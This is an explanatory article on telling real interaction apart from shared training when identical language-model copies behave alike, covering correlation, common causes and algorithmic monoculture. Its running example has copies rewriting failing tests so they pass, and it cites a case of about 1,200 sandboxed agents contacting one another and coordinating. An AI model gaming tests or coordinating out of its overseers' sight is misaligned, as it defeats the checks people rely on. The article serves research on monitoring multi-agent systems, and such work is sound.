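# Telling Interaction Apart from Shared Training in Groups of Identical Language-Model Copies

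## What is the problem when copies of one model act alike?

A language model is a computer program that reads text and produces more text. Many copies of one model can run at the same time, each with its own input and output. Researchers use copies of a single model to build systems such as debating teams, simulated survey samples and simulations of whole societies (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026, *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*). When the copies in such a group behave alike, there are two possible explanations. The copies may have affected one another, as people do when they talk. Or each copy may have arrived at the behaviour separately, because they are all the same model and were given the same text.

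Suppose a hundred copies of a model are each asked to repair a program that fails a test, and ninety of them leave the program alone and rewrite the test so that it passes. Someone reading the logs has to decide whether the copies coordinated. If ninety out of a hundred programmers in separate offices had done this, most readers would suspect that they had communicated. The same behavior is much weaker evidence of communication between copies, because whatever led one copy to rewrite the test was also present in the others.

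Biologists face a similar problem when they study groups of animals. If a hawk passes over a pond and all the beetles on the surface dart away, each beetle may have seen the hawk and fled independently, or a few may have seen it and the rest reacted to the ripples. Romey and Lamb (2015) write in *Flash Expansion Threshold in Whirligig Swarms* that studies of collective motion typically cannot tell a response to the group from a response to the predator. They got around this by painting over the upward-facing eyes of some beetles. In some groups, animals do influence one another. Herbert-Read, Buhl and colleagues (2015) found in *Initiation and spread of escape waves within animal groups* that, in schools of fish, the small percentage of individuals that detect the danger start a wave of escape.

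### Weights, context and temperature

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model responds to any given text. Running a copy means loading the weights into a computer and applying them to some text, called the copy's context. The context consists of the copy's instructions, any documents and feedback, its stored memory, and any messages from other copies. Since all copies of a model have the same weights, their outputs can differ only because of differences in context or chance.

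A model's replies can vary because at each step it computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the software then draws one according to those probabilities. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a model as a mapping from an input to a probability distribution over actions. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors higher-scoring options. At temperature T, an option whose score is g higher than another's is e^(g/T) times as likely to be drawn. When T is near zero, the software almost always draws the top option, and as T rises, the probabilities become more equal.

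Copies of a model often give the same answer even though each one samples its output at random. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, by now an older model, for a uniformly random whole number from 1 to 100. In 200 separate calls at temperature 1.0, 78% of the answers were 42. On some related tasks, where the instructions asked for a choice with stated probabilities, the model's score for the top option was 14 units higher than for the next. Turning that lead into a 70/30 split would require a temperature near 17, and the service allows at most 2.

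A newer model shows the same thing on a larger scale. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept giving the same PIN when asked for a random four-digit one, out of 10,000 possibilities. Most of the other models tested chose PINs close to uniformly.

### Correlation, shared cause and influence

Two outputs agree when they are the same, whereas two events A and B are positively correlated when P(A and B) is greater than P(A) × P(B). Outputs can therefore agree often without being correlated. For example, if each GPT-4o call returns the number 42 with probability 0.78 and the calls are independent, two calls both return 42 with probability 0.78 × 0.78, or about 61%. The correlation is zero because an observer who already knows the model and the prompt learns nothing about the second call from the first.

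The outputs become correlated if the observer does not know which model is answering. Jang and colleagues found that five other model families had their own favourite numbers on this task, among them 73, 47 and 53. A first answer of 73 therefore makes a second 73 from the same unknown model much more likely. The calls themselves are unchanged, but the observer's calculation now allows a cause common to both, the model's identity, to vary.

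A shared cause is anything that acts on several copies and makes their outputs alike without one copy affecting another. Common weights and a common prompt are examples. One copy influences another if the second copy's output would have been different had the first acted differently. Interaction is influence that passes between copies through messages or anything else that one copy changes and another reads, such as a file.

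Copies can interact in this sense without intending to. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes agents that had access to a common store but were not told it was shared. Agents running a model of the GPT-5.4 family wrote their half of the work there in 48 of 50 test worlds, and in every one they read a value that another agent had written. The paper distinguishes access, influence and intent. A copy may have access to another's notes without opening them, or may read them without changing what it does. If the notes do change what it does, neither copy need have intended that.

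Conversely, copies can match deliberately without influencing each other. Ballestero and colleagues posed open questions, such as naming a city, and rewarded subjects for giving the same answer as an unseen partner. Copies of one model matched 72% of the time on average, compared with 31% for human pairs. The partners exchanged no messages, but each copy could look for the obvious answer and expect its partner to choose it too. Game theorists rightly call this coordination, so when examining a log, it is better to ask whether one copy would have acted differently if the other had than whether the copies coordinated.

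### Reichenbach's principle and screening off

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the reasoning a formal shape in *The Direction of Time*, which appeared in 1956, after his death. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) sets it out, a correlation between A and B means that A causes B, or B causes A, or an earlier event C causes both. In the common-cause case, C makes each event more likely, and

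P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C),

with the same equation holding when C is absent. Reichenbach's term for this is that C screens A off from B. Once C is held fixed, the correlation is gone.

His own example is a touring theatre company. The leading man and the leading lady seldom fall ill, but they tend to do so on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is tainted on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on others. Each is then ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but the true figure is 7.3%. On nights with tainted food, both are ill with probability 0.64, which is 0.8 × 0.8. For someone who already knows whether the food was tainted, learning that one actor is ill doesn't change the probability that the other is.

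Copies of a model have two common causes of their behavior, the weights and the task, and their choices generally stay correlated unless both are held fixed. In practice it is easy to overlook one. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested groups of four separate calls, each choosing whether to take part or stay out, with a target of one third taking part. The prompt also contained an identifier, a long random string irrelevant to the task. When all four calls received the same identifier, 91% of groups running GPT-6 Sol and 88% of those running Gemini 3.8 Flash were unanimous, compared with the 19% and 22% expected from independent choices. With private identifiers, the group results came close to those of independent choice. An observer who had checked the model and the instructions but forgotten the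 identifier would have found a strong unexplained dependence, and might well have attributed it to communication that never took place.

The opposite mistake is to hold too much fixed. When one copy's message changes what another does, that message is part of the second copy's context. If an observer holds that whole context fixed, the statistics will no longer show the first copy's influence, because an intermediate link in a causal chain screens off a correlation just as a common cause does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* makes the general point that not everything that screens off a correlation is a common cause. The observer should therefore hold fixed the weights and whatever reached the copies from outside the group, but let the messages vary. Any dependence that remains must come from a channel between the copies or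 from a shared cause the observer has missed.

One of the principle's disputed cases matters to anyone who studies long logs. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so they are correlated, but nobody supposes that they have a common cause. Successive readings of a rising quantity are not independent samples, so a correlation between two such series may not be evidence of any causal link. The lengths of two copies' answers would be correlated in the same way if both copies gave shorter answers as their contexts filled up.

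### Two diagrams that predict the same log

Arrows in these diagrams run from cause to effect.

```
  Shared cause only             Shared cause and influence

   weights + task                    weights + task
     /        \                        /        \
    v          v                      v          v
 copy A      copy B                copy A ----> copy B
```

Both diagrams include the shared cause, because copies that talk to one another are still copies. The diagrams differ by a single arrow, and we can't tell from agreement alone whether that arrow is there. Take the hundred copies again. On the left-hand diagram, each copy might rewrite the test with probability 0.9 whatever the others do, so about ninety do it. On the right-hand diagram, a copy working alone might do it with probability only 0.05. About five think of it, one of them leaves a note in a folder that all can read,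 and most of the rest follow, so the total is again about ninety. Because both accounts predict the observed number, it is no reason to prefer either. Without the folder, about ninety copies would still rewrite the test on the left-hand diagram, but only about five would on the right-hand one.

When people make the same unusual choice, it suggests contact, because each person would probably have chosen something else alone. Copies of a model can take the same unusual step without contact, because a choice that seems rare to an observer may be common under the model's own distribution. The PIN that Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept producing would be rare only if all 10,000 possible PINs were equally likely.

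How similar models' answers seem depends on what they are compared with. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that 25 different models, asked for a metaphor about time, produced two clusters of answers, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 answers from 15 models and found the river in 80.5% of them, so they accept that the answers are concentrated. But they object that the original study compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to look different. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, 20% to 32% passed the original threshold for convergence. Some of the effect survived the stricter comparison, but much of the similarity came from answering the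 same question.

Even a well-established shared cause may not explain a particular episode. On a night when both actors are ill, the probability that they ate tainted food is about 88%, so there is about a 12% chance that they did not. Similarly, a model's known habit of rewriting tests would not rule out communication between its copies on a particular occasion. Copies do sometimes communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes an incident in which about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes were in contact and coordinated work over several days.

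### What depends on the answer

A claim of emergence, meaning that a group has a norm or a goal its members lack on their own, requires evidence that the copies influenced one another. If ninety copies would each rewrite the test when run alone, the habit comes from the model and should be addressed through its training or instructions. Intervening in the folder makes sense if the habit spread through it. A claim of group agency requires more evidence than influence alone. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* documents real influence, but its measure neither requires nor shows that the agents intended to coordinate.

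Zheng and colleagues show that most of an apparent social effect can arise without a partner. Eight copies talked in pairs about a budget for 30 rounds, and the researchers measured how far their answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire moved. The answers moved 0.917 points more than those of copies that had the same briefing but no conversation. Answers from copies that made as many calls alone, reading only their own earlier output, moved 0.688 points more than the same baseline. The remaining difference of 0.230 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from slightly below zero to 0.484.

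Whether the copies interact also affects how much evidence they provide. If a hundred copies never communicate, their answers to a prompt are a hundred separate observations of how the model behaves on it. They provide much less evidence about whether the answer is true than a hundred independent sources would, because all the copies share any error in the weights. Once copies interact, their answers are no longer separate observations even of the model's behaviour, and Zheng and colleagues count each interacting group as one observation.

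Three checkers who each miss 20% of errors will all miss the same error 0.8% of the time if they fail independently, and up to 20% of the time if they fail together. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested copies of language models as observers in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and found that they failed together far more often than independence predicts. Most of this association arose because some cases were hard for every observer, which alone predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the independent rate. Mixing different models removed the part due to shared weights, but some cases were still hard for every observer. A team of copies may still beat one copy working once, but this could be because the team makes several attempts, which can help even if the copies never communicate.

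## Why do copies that never communicate give correlated outputs?

A model with fixed weights has one probability distribution over outputs for each context, so two copies that receive the same context in separate calls give independent outputs. Across many contexts, however, their outputs are correlated, because the distribution changes with the context in the same way for both copies. For example, both copies will probably be right on an easy question and wrong on a hard one.

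### Splitting the covariance

Let Y₁ and Y₂ be the outputs of two copies, expressed as numbers, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let X be the context, which varies from question to question. The covariance of the outputs is E[Y₁Y₂] − E[Y₁]E[Y₂], where E stands for an average, and it is positive when the two outputs tend to be high together and low together. Write m(X) = E[Y | X] for the average output in context X, which is the same for both copies. Within a single context,

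E[Y₁Y₂ | X] = Cov(Y₁, Y₂ | X) + m(X)².

Now average both sides over contexts and subtract E[Y₁]E[Y₂], which equals the square of the average of m(X). The average of m(X)² minus the square of its average is the variance of m(X), so

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = E[Cov(Y₁, Y₂ | X)] + Var(E[Y | X]).

The variance at the end is the shared cause's contribution, and it measures how much the average output changes with the context, which affects both copies in the same way. The other term is the covariance within a context, which is zero for separately sampled copies. Messages between copies can make it nonzero, but so can any shared cause that the observer has left out of X, such as the random identifier in the experiments of Ezaki and colleagues.

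If separately sampled copies have the same conditional mean m(X) given the context X, the covariance of their outputs across contexts is Var(m(X)), which cannot be negative. Copies with different instructions can have different conditional means, so their outputs have covariance Cov(m₁(X), m₂(X)), which can be negative. For example, if one copy lists the strengths of each business plan and another lists the weaknesses, good plans will produce long lists from the first and short lists from the second. The list lengths would then be negatively correlated, as if the copies had divided the work between them.

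### Right and wrong answers

Suppose a copy answers item k correctly with probability p_k, and p is the average of p_k over all items. The shared-cause term is then Var(p_k). A single right-or-wrong output has variance p(1 − p), and dividing by it turns the covariance into a correlation:

ρ = Var(p_k) / (p(1 − p)).

Statisticians call this kind of correlation an intraclass correlation (ρ). In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) apply it to repeated samples from one model and point out that ρ measures differences in difficulty between items, not interaction between agents.

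For example, if a copy has a 0.9 chance of success on half the items and a 0.1 chance on the other half, its average is 0.5. Every p_k differs from that average by 0.4, so the variance is 0.16 and ρ = 0.16/0.25 = 0.64.

| | Items with p_k = 0.9 | Items with p_k = 0.1 | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy is right | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Both copies are right | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Both would be right if independent | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
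| Copies are both right or both wrong | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Correlation | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |

Seeing that one copy was right should raise an observer's estimate of the other's chance of being right from 50% to 82%, unless the observer already knows which kind of item the copies faced, in which case the estimate should not change. The correlation is zero on every item and appears only in the column that pools the items.

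The value of ρ depends on the test as much as on the model. If the researcher drops the hard half of the items, every p_k is 0.9 and ρ falls to zero, even though the copies agree as often as before. If every item is one the model always gets right or always gets wrong, ρ is 1.

If each copy is right with probability p, and the correlation between two copies' correctness is ρ, then both are right or both are wrong with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). In *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew 32 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on a set of school arithmetic problems. Single answers were right 79% of the time and ρ was about 0.59, so the formula gives 86% agreement, which is what they observed. Independent copies with the same accuracy would agree only 67% of the time.

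### The effective number of copies

Correlation limits what a researcher gains by averaging over more copies. Take N outputs, each with variance σ², and let every pair have correlation ρ. The variance of their average adds up N variances and N(N − 1) covariances:

Var(average) = (Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²) / N² = σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

An average of M independent outputs has variance σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number,

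M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

which approaches 1/ρ as N grows. The survey statistician Leslie Kish used the same correction for samples in which people from one neighborhood resemble each other. With ρ = 0.64, five copies are worth 1.40 independent ones and a hundred are worth 1.55. No number of copies is worth more than 1/0.64, or about 1.6.

This number applies to estimates of performance across items. A hundred copies still count as a hundred observations when estimating what the model does on one particular item.

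Forecasts that ignore the correlation can be badly wrong. If the 32 answers in Yu and colleagues' experiment had been independent across problems, a majority vote would have been right almost every time. It was right 81.9% of the time, barely better than a single answer. For Mistral-7B, a weaker model whose single answers were right about 43% of the time, the independence formula predicted that voting would cut accuracy to 20.6%, but it stayed at 42.4%. A calculation that let the success rate vary from problem to problem came within 1.5 percentage points of the results it was fitted to. On problems kept out of the fit, it was off by 3.3 to 4.8 points, compared with 18 to 24 for the independence formula.

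### How large the correlation is within one model

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured ρ for 13 open-weight models on five tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Across models and tests, ρ ranged from 0.53 to 0.97, with a mean of 0.78. At that mean, an unlimited number of copies would be equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones.

They also checked whether conditional independence describes real groups. For each question, they estimated the model's answer distribution from up to 90 answers, simulated teams by drawing from it independently, and compared the simulated votes with those of real teams whose members had not communicated. Across 650 combinations of model, test and team size, predicted and observed accuracy differed by an average of 0.48 percentage points. Vote accuracy could miss some kinds of dependence, but the close fit suggests that the serving software added little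 dependence between these copies' answers.

Raising the temperature weakened the correlation but did not remove it. For Qwen2.5-7B on a hard arithmetic test, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased the average number of distinct answers among 30 copies from 3.3 to 13.0 and lowered ρ from 0.92 to 0.75. The correlation was also weaker in the two models that reasoned before answering, where ρ averaged 0.66, compared with 0.81 in the rest. The prompts asked for the answer before the explanation, which probably raised the correlation in most of the models. All the models had at most 20 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the largest current systems.

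Numerical estimates show the shared cause more directly. Fermi problems, which take their name from the physicist Enrico Fermi, ask for a rough value of a quantity that nobody is expected to know, and researchers usually score them by orders of magnitude. If x is the estimate and g the reference value, the error is log₁₀(x/g), so an answer ten times too large has an error of 1. Let b_k be the model's average error on question k and σ_k² the variance of its copies' errors around that average. For the average of N copies' errors,

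mean squared error = E[b_k²] + E[σ_k²] / N.

Increasing the number of copies N shrinks only the term containing σ_k², because all copies share the bias b_k. In the ten models that Fortuna and Bertalanič analyzed on 529 questions, shared bias made up 87% of the squared error, and the intraclass correlation of the errors ranged from 0.70 to 0.95. Thirty copies together came within a factor of ten of the reference value on 33.4% of questions, compared with 31.6% for one copy.

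Part of this shared error came from the test itself. A wrong reference value adds the same error to every copy's score, and some references were implausible, including one that gave a person about 2 × 10⁹⁰ ancestors. After the researchers removed 144 questions with such references, the shared part was still 82%.

One of their examples shows how specific a shared error can be. They asked five copies of Qwen2.5-7B how long a line all the people in Australia would make if they joined hands. Before any copy could read another's answer, all five multiplied the population by an arm span, and four then reported about a tenth of the product in their own working. The researchers drew this case at random from 115 in which the copies agreed closely on a wrong value, so it is not typical of all questions.

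### Repetition in open-ended writing

*Artificial Hivemind* collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, which have no single right answer, at temperature 1.0. Each answer was converted into a vector, and the similarity of two answers was measured by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is close to 1 for near-paraphrases. In 79% of the model-and-request combinations, the average similarity among the 50 answers was above 0.8. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Raising the temperature to 2.0, with a rule that discards words much less likely than the most likely one, reduced near-duplicates, but 61.2% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

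The gap between 0.1 and 0.8 measures the shared-cause term in the covariance formula. If each vector has length 1, the expected similarity of two separately sampled answers to the same request is the squared length of the average vector for that request. For answers to unrelated requests, the expected similarity is the squared length of the average vector over all requests. The mean difference between the two is the variance of the conditional average, which is the shared-cause term. A large gap therefore shows that the request largely determines the answer, which would also be true of any writer who stays on topic.

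Schaeffer and colleagues found nearly the same repetition in 15 newer models, where answers from the same model to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.805. Answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, so repeated ideas can explain only a small part of the rise from 0.1. Neither study has a usable human sample, so we don't know how much people would repeat themselves on the same requests.

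### From weights to feedback

Copies with the same weights can agree on a wrong answer even when there is no obvious reason to choose it. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) asked GPT-4o nine multiple-choice questions 1,200 times each, shuffling the three options and leaving out the passage that contained the answer. On three questions, the model chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time. Bradley doubts that the model had seen the test in training, since it would then have favored the right answers. When he gave the model only the options, without the question, it kept its favorite for one question and switched to a different option for another. Different models also share some errors, though copies of one model share all their weights.

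Training on human preferences often narrows the distribution of answers further. Developers usually train a model to predict text, then on example answers, and then on judgments about which of two answers is better. A common version of this last stage rewards preferred answers and penalizes departures from the starting model. The ideal solution gives answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β), where π₀(y) is its starting probability, r(y) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model starts with two equally likely answers, so that two copies match half the time. With β = 0.1, a reward difference of only 0.3 makes one answer about 20 times as likely as the other, and the copies match 91% of the time.

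*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters favor answers the untuned model was already likely to give, even when the alternatives are just as correct. If so, a reward that reproduced their judgments perfectly would still push the model toward the conventional answer. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which two standard methods of preference training both made models' outputs less varied.

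Models can lose variety at different stages of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed Olmo 3, an open model family with published versions from every stage of training, along three training routes. It attributed the loss to the weights rather than to writing out reasoning before an answer. Jang and colleagues likewise link the failure to choose at random to training on instructions. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models varied more than the human-written data they were meant to match, so tuned copies are not necessarily repetitive.

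Instructions are a shared cause that a researcher can vary without retraining the model. Yu and colleagues gave eight copies the same problem in eight differently structured prompts, for example one asking for algebra and another for an estimate. The correlation was lower than among eight copies given a single prompt in 55 of 60 combinations of model and test, and it fell by 16% on average over all 60. Most of the correlation remained, as one would expect if the weights and the problem are the larger causes. In the worst exception, the correlation rose by 90% because a very small model was guessing between two options and the varied prompts pushed its copies toward the letter B, which made up 77% of their answers.

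Rewriting one prompt for all the copies is a different intervention, because the copies still share a prompt and only the distribution of their answers changes. Schaeffer and colleagues tried several rewordings of their request for a metaphor, including one that cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery. Under the strongest rewording, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

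A search tool can make copies' answers correlated even on a single question. Suppose the tool returns a current page 80% of the time and an outdated one otherwise, and a copy answers correctly with probability 0.9 after reading the current page and 0.1 after reading the outdated one. If all the copies use the result of one search, their answers have a correlation of 0.53 over repeated runs of the same question. If each copy runs its own search and the results vary independently, the correlation is zero.

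Feedback can keep copies similar even when they don't communicate. In a long task, each copy reads its own earlier attempts, so their contexts diverge, but a grader that returns the same error message to all of them makes their next attempts more similar. If the grader is faulty, they may all adopt the same faulty repair. Feedback explains the similarity without interaction only if what each copy receives depends on its own work alone. A ranking against the other copies, or a test result from a server that another copy has altered, depends on what the others did, so it is a channel for interaction.

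### Temperature zero, seeds and caches

At temperature zero, the model chooses words without randomness, so every p_k is 0 or 1. On any test where the model gets some items right and others wrong, ρ is then 1. A hundred copies give no more information than one. The covariance within each context is still zero, because the output in that context never varies.

Copies can also give correlated outputs because they share a seed, the number that starts the software's sequence of pseudorandom draws. Two copies with the same context and the same seed draw the same words, even at a high temperature. Changing the shared seed can change the outputs, but they still match each other, so their covariance within that context equals the variance of a single output. A service that stores its reply to one request and returns it for the next identical request has the same effect.

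Real systems don't always reproduce outputs exactly, even with the same seed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the random draws but not the arithmetic that produces the probabilities. Computers round their results, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and a server may add numbers in a different order depending on which requests it processes together. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and that word then affects the rest of the text. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such variation hardly affects options with probabilities near 0 or 1 but matters for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

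Many servers save the intermediate calculations for the opening of a prompt and reuse them when another request begins the same way, which can also make outputs diverge. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates this source by sending every request alone, so that no other request can affect the arithmetic. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs and offers a seed setting and a system identifier to help users track changes. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that engineers at Thinking Machines Lab obtained identical outputs in 1,000 runs of one model by fixing the order of the arithmetic, which reduced the system's throughput by about 61.5%.

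When a server processes several copies' requests together, one copy's request can change how numbers are rounded in the computation for another's. This is strictly a form of influence, because the second copy's output might have been different if the first had sent nothing. But the rounding carries no information about what the first copy wrote, and there is no reason to expect it to make the outputs more alike.

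## Does using different models remove the shared cause?

Giving each member of a group a different model removes shared weights as a possible cause of agreement, but some correlation remains because different models often learn from overlapping data and the members usually still work on the same task. Much of the research on how much correlation remains grew out of a worry that organizations that should be deciding separately would all come to use the same software.

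### One ranking for every employer

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region planted with a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that algorithmic monoculture can do harm without any such disaster, and even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaced.

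In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own human evaluator rank the candidates or buy a ranking from a vendor. The two human evaluators err independently, but the vendor sells both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the remaining candidate it ranks highest.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. A human evaluator ranks them correctly with probability 0.5 and otherwise at random, while the algorithm ranks them correctly with probability 0.53 and otherwise at random. The firm that hires first then gets a candidate worth 75 on average if it uses its evaluator and 76.5 if it uses the algorithm. A firm's average results over both hiring orders are as follows.

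| | Other firm uses its evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its evaluator | 63.54 | 63.10 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 64.73 | 63.25 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. They then get 63.25 each, less than the 63.54 they would have had with two human evaluators.

The loss comes from the second hire. When both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the second name on the shared list. In this example that person is worth 50 on average, no more than a candidate picked at random. With separate evaluators, the second hire is worth 52.1, because the second firm still gets its own first choice when the two rankings have different top names. The algorithm therefore raises the value of the first hire by 1.5 and lowers that of the second by 2.1.

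Kleinberg and Raghavan's general proof assumes that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice is better on average than its second, and that the firm hiring second does better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. When a firm's competitor uses the algorithm, the firm prefers its own human evaluator if the algorithm is only as accurate as a human, and prefers the algorithm if it is almost perfect. At some accuracy in between, the firm is indifferent. It then does as well by sharing the algorithm as by using a human evaluator against a competitor with the algorithm, but it would do better than either if both firms used human evaluators. This remains true if the algorithm is slightly more accurate, even though each firm then strictly prefers it. In the example, sharing the algorithm leaves both firms worse off when its accuracy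 is between about 0.526 and 0.542. Above that range, both firms do better with the algorithm even when they share it.

The two firms also interact, because the first hire removes a candidate from the pool. Interaction of this kind can make decisions less alike. When both firms use the algorithm, that shared cause makes their rankings identical, but the second firm has to hire someone else because its top choice is already taken.

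### Shared components and joint failure

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, widened the definition to include systems that are merely built from some of the same parts, such as training data or a base model that developers adapt to several tasks. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that such systems will fail the same people more often. To test it, they divide the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected from independent systems:

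H = P(every system fails the same person) / (product of the systems' failure rates).

A value of 1 means that joint failures are as common as independence predicts. For two systems that each fail at rate f and whose errors have correlation ρ, the probability of a joint failure is f² + ρf(1 − f), so

H = 1 + ρ(1 − f)/f.

With a correlation of 0.5, H is 1.5 if each system fails half the time and 5.5 if each fails 10% of the time. A higher H among more accurate systems is therefore not by itself a sign of stronger correlation.

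This ratio measures a shared cause, not influence. Suppose two systems never fail on the easier half of cases and fail independently with probability 0.2 on the harder half. Each fails on 10% of cases and both fail on 2%, so H is 2, although neither system affects the other. They need not share a component either, since the difficulty of the cases is enough to produce this result. To measure a component's contribution, a researcher has to vary whether the systems share it while keeping the cases the same.

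Bommasani and colleagues did this with training data. For example, they used US census records to train separate models to predict whether a person had a job, whether they had health insurance, and how their income compared with the poverty line. All the models learned from the same people's records in one condition, and each learned from different people in the same population in the other. Joint failures were generally more common when the models shared records, though not always. In the comparison they show in most detail, on German credit records, the models' individual error rates were nearly identical in the two conditions, so comparing accuracy would have missed the difference in joint failures.

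The results for shared base models were mixed. On a task with photographs of celebrities, models that the researchers trained from scratch failed together more often than models adapted from CLIP, a large vision model, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The researchers suggest that CLIP's much broader training kept the adapted models from learning the peculiarities of the celebrity photographs. With a language model, adaptation that left 99.92% of the shared parameters unchanged produced about as much joint failure as adaptation that adjusted all of them. The number of parts two systems share is therefore a poor guide to how correlated they will be.

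### How often different language models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. They used results from two public leaderboards. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, and pairs that were both wrong agreed 42.3% of the time on average. If models chose among the wrong options at random, the figure would be 12.7%. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions, and the average was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM exceeded the chance rate.

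They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and measured how strongly the models' differences from human ratings were correlated. They then ran a regression on each dataset to estimate which features of a pair of models were associated with more similar errors. The last row of this table is the sum of the regression's three accuracy terms for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

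| | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 (not significant) |
| Same base architecture | +0.076 | not included | not included |
| Both models more accurate | +0.050 | +0.135 | +0.086 |

A shared developer or architecture mattered more on Hugging Face, and accuracy mattered more on HELM. The features explained 34% to 62% of the variation among pairs, so a model's name and maker can be a poor guide to which other models share its errors. On HELM, for example, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

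These figures overstate what common training contributes. The chance rates are accurate only if all wrong options are equally tempting, but a well-written question often has one wrong option that attracts anyone who doesn't quite know the answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models may tend to choose options closer to correct. A mistake in the answer key would also make two good models appear to share an error when both chose the right answer.

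Overall agreement is a worse measure, since it rises with accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. An existing measure, error consistency, corrects for this by testing whether two models are right and wrong on the same questions more often than their accuracies predict, but it ignores whether they gave the same wrong answer. Goel and colleagues (2025) proposed a replacement in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the measure adjusts for accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probabilities each model gives to all the options as well as its final choice. It still treats all wrong options alike. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

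*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) grouped 15 models by how often they chose the same option on 305 questions. Claude Opus 4.5 was grouped with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model of similar accuracy, and not with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which comes from its own developer. This is weak evidence about shared errors, because accurate models agree whenever they are right. The wrong answers are more informative. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

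### Is a monoculture always worse?

Kim and colleagues used the résumé ratings to simulate labor markets. In one simulation, each firm interviewed the top quarter of its applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003). When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20% got no interview. If all the firms had used one model, they would have interviewed the same quarter, and the other 75% would have got no interview.

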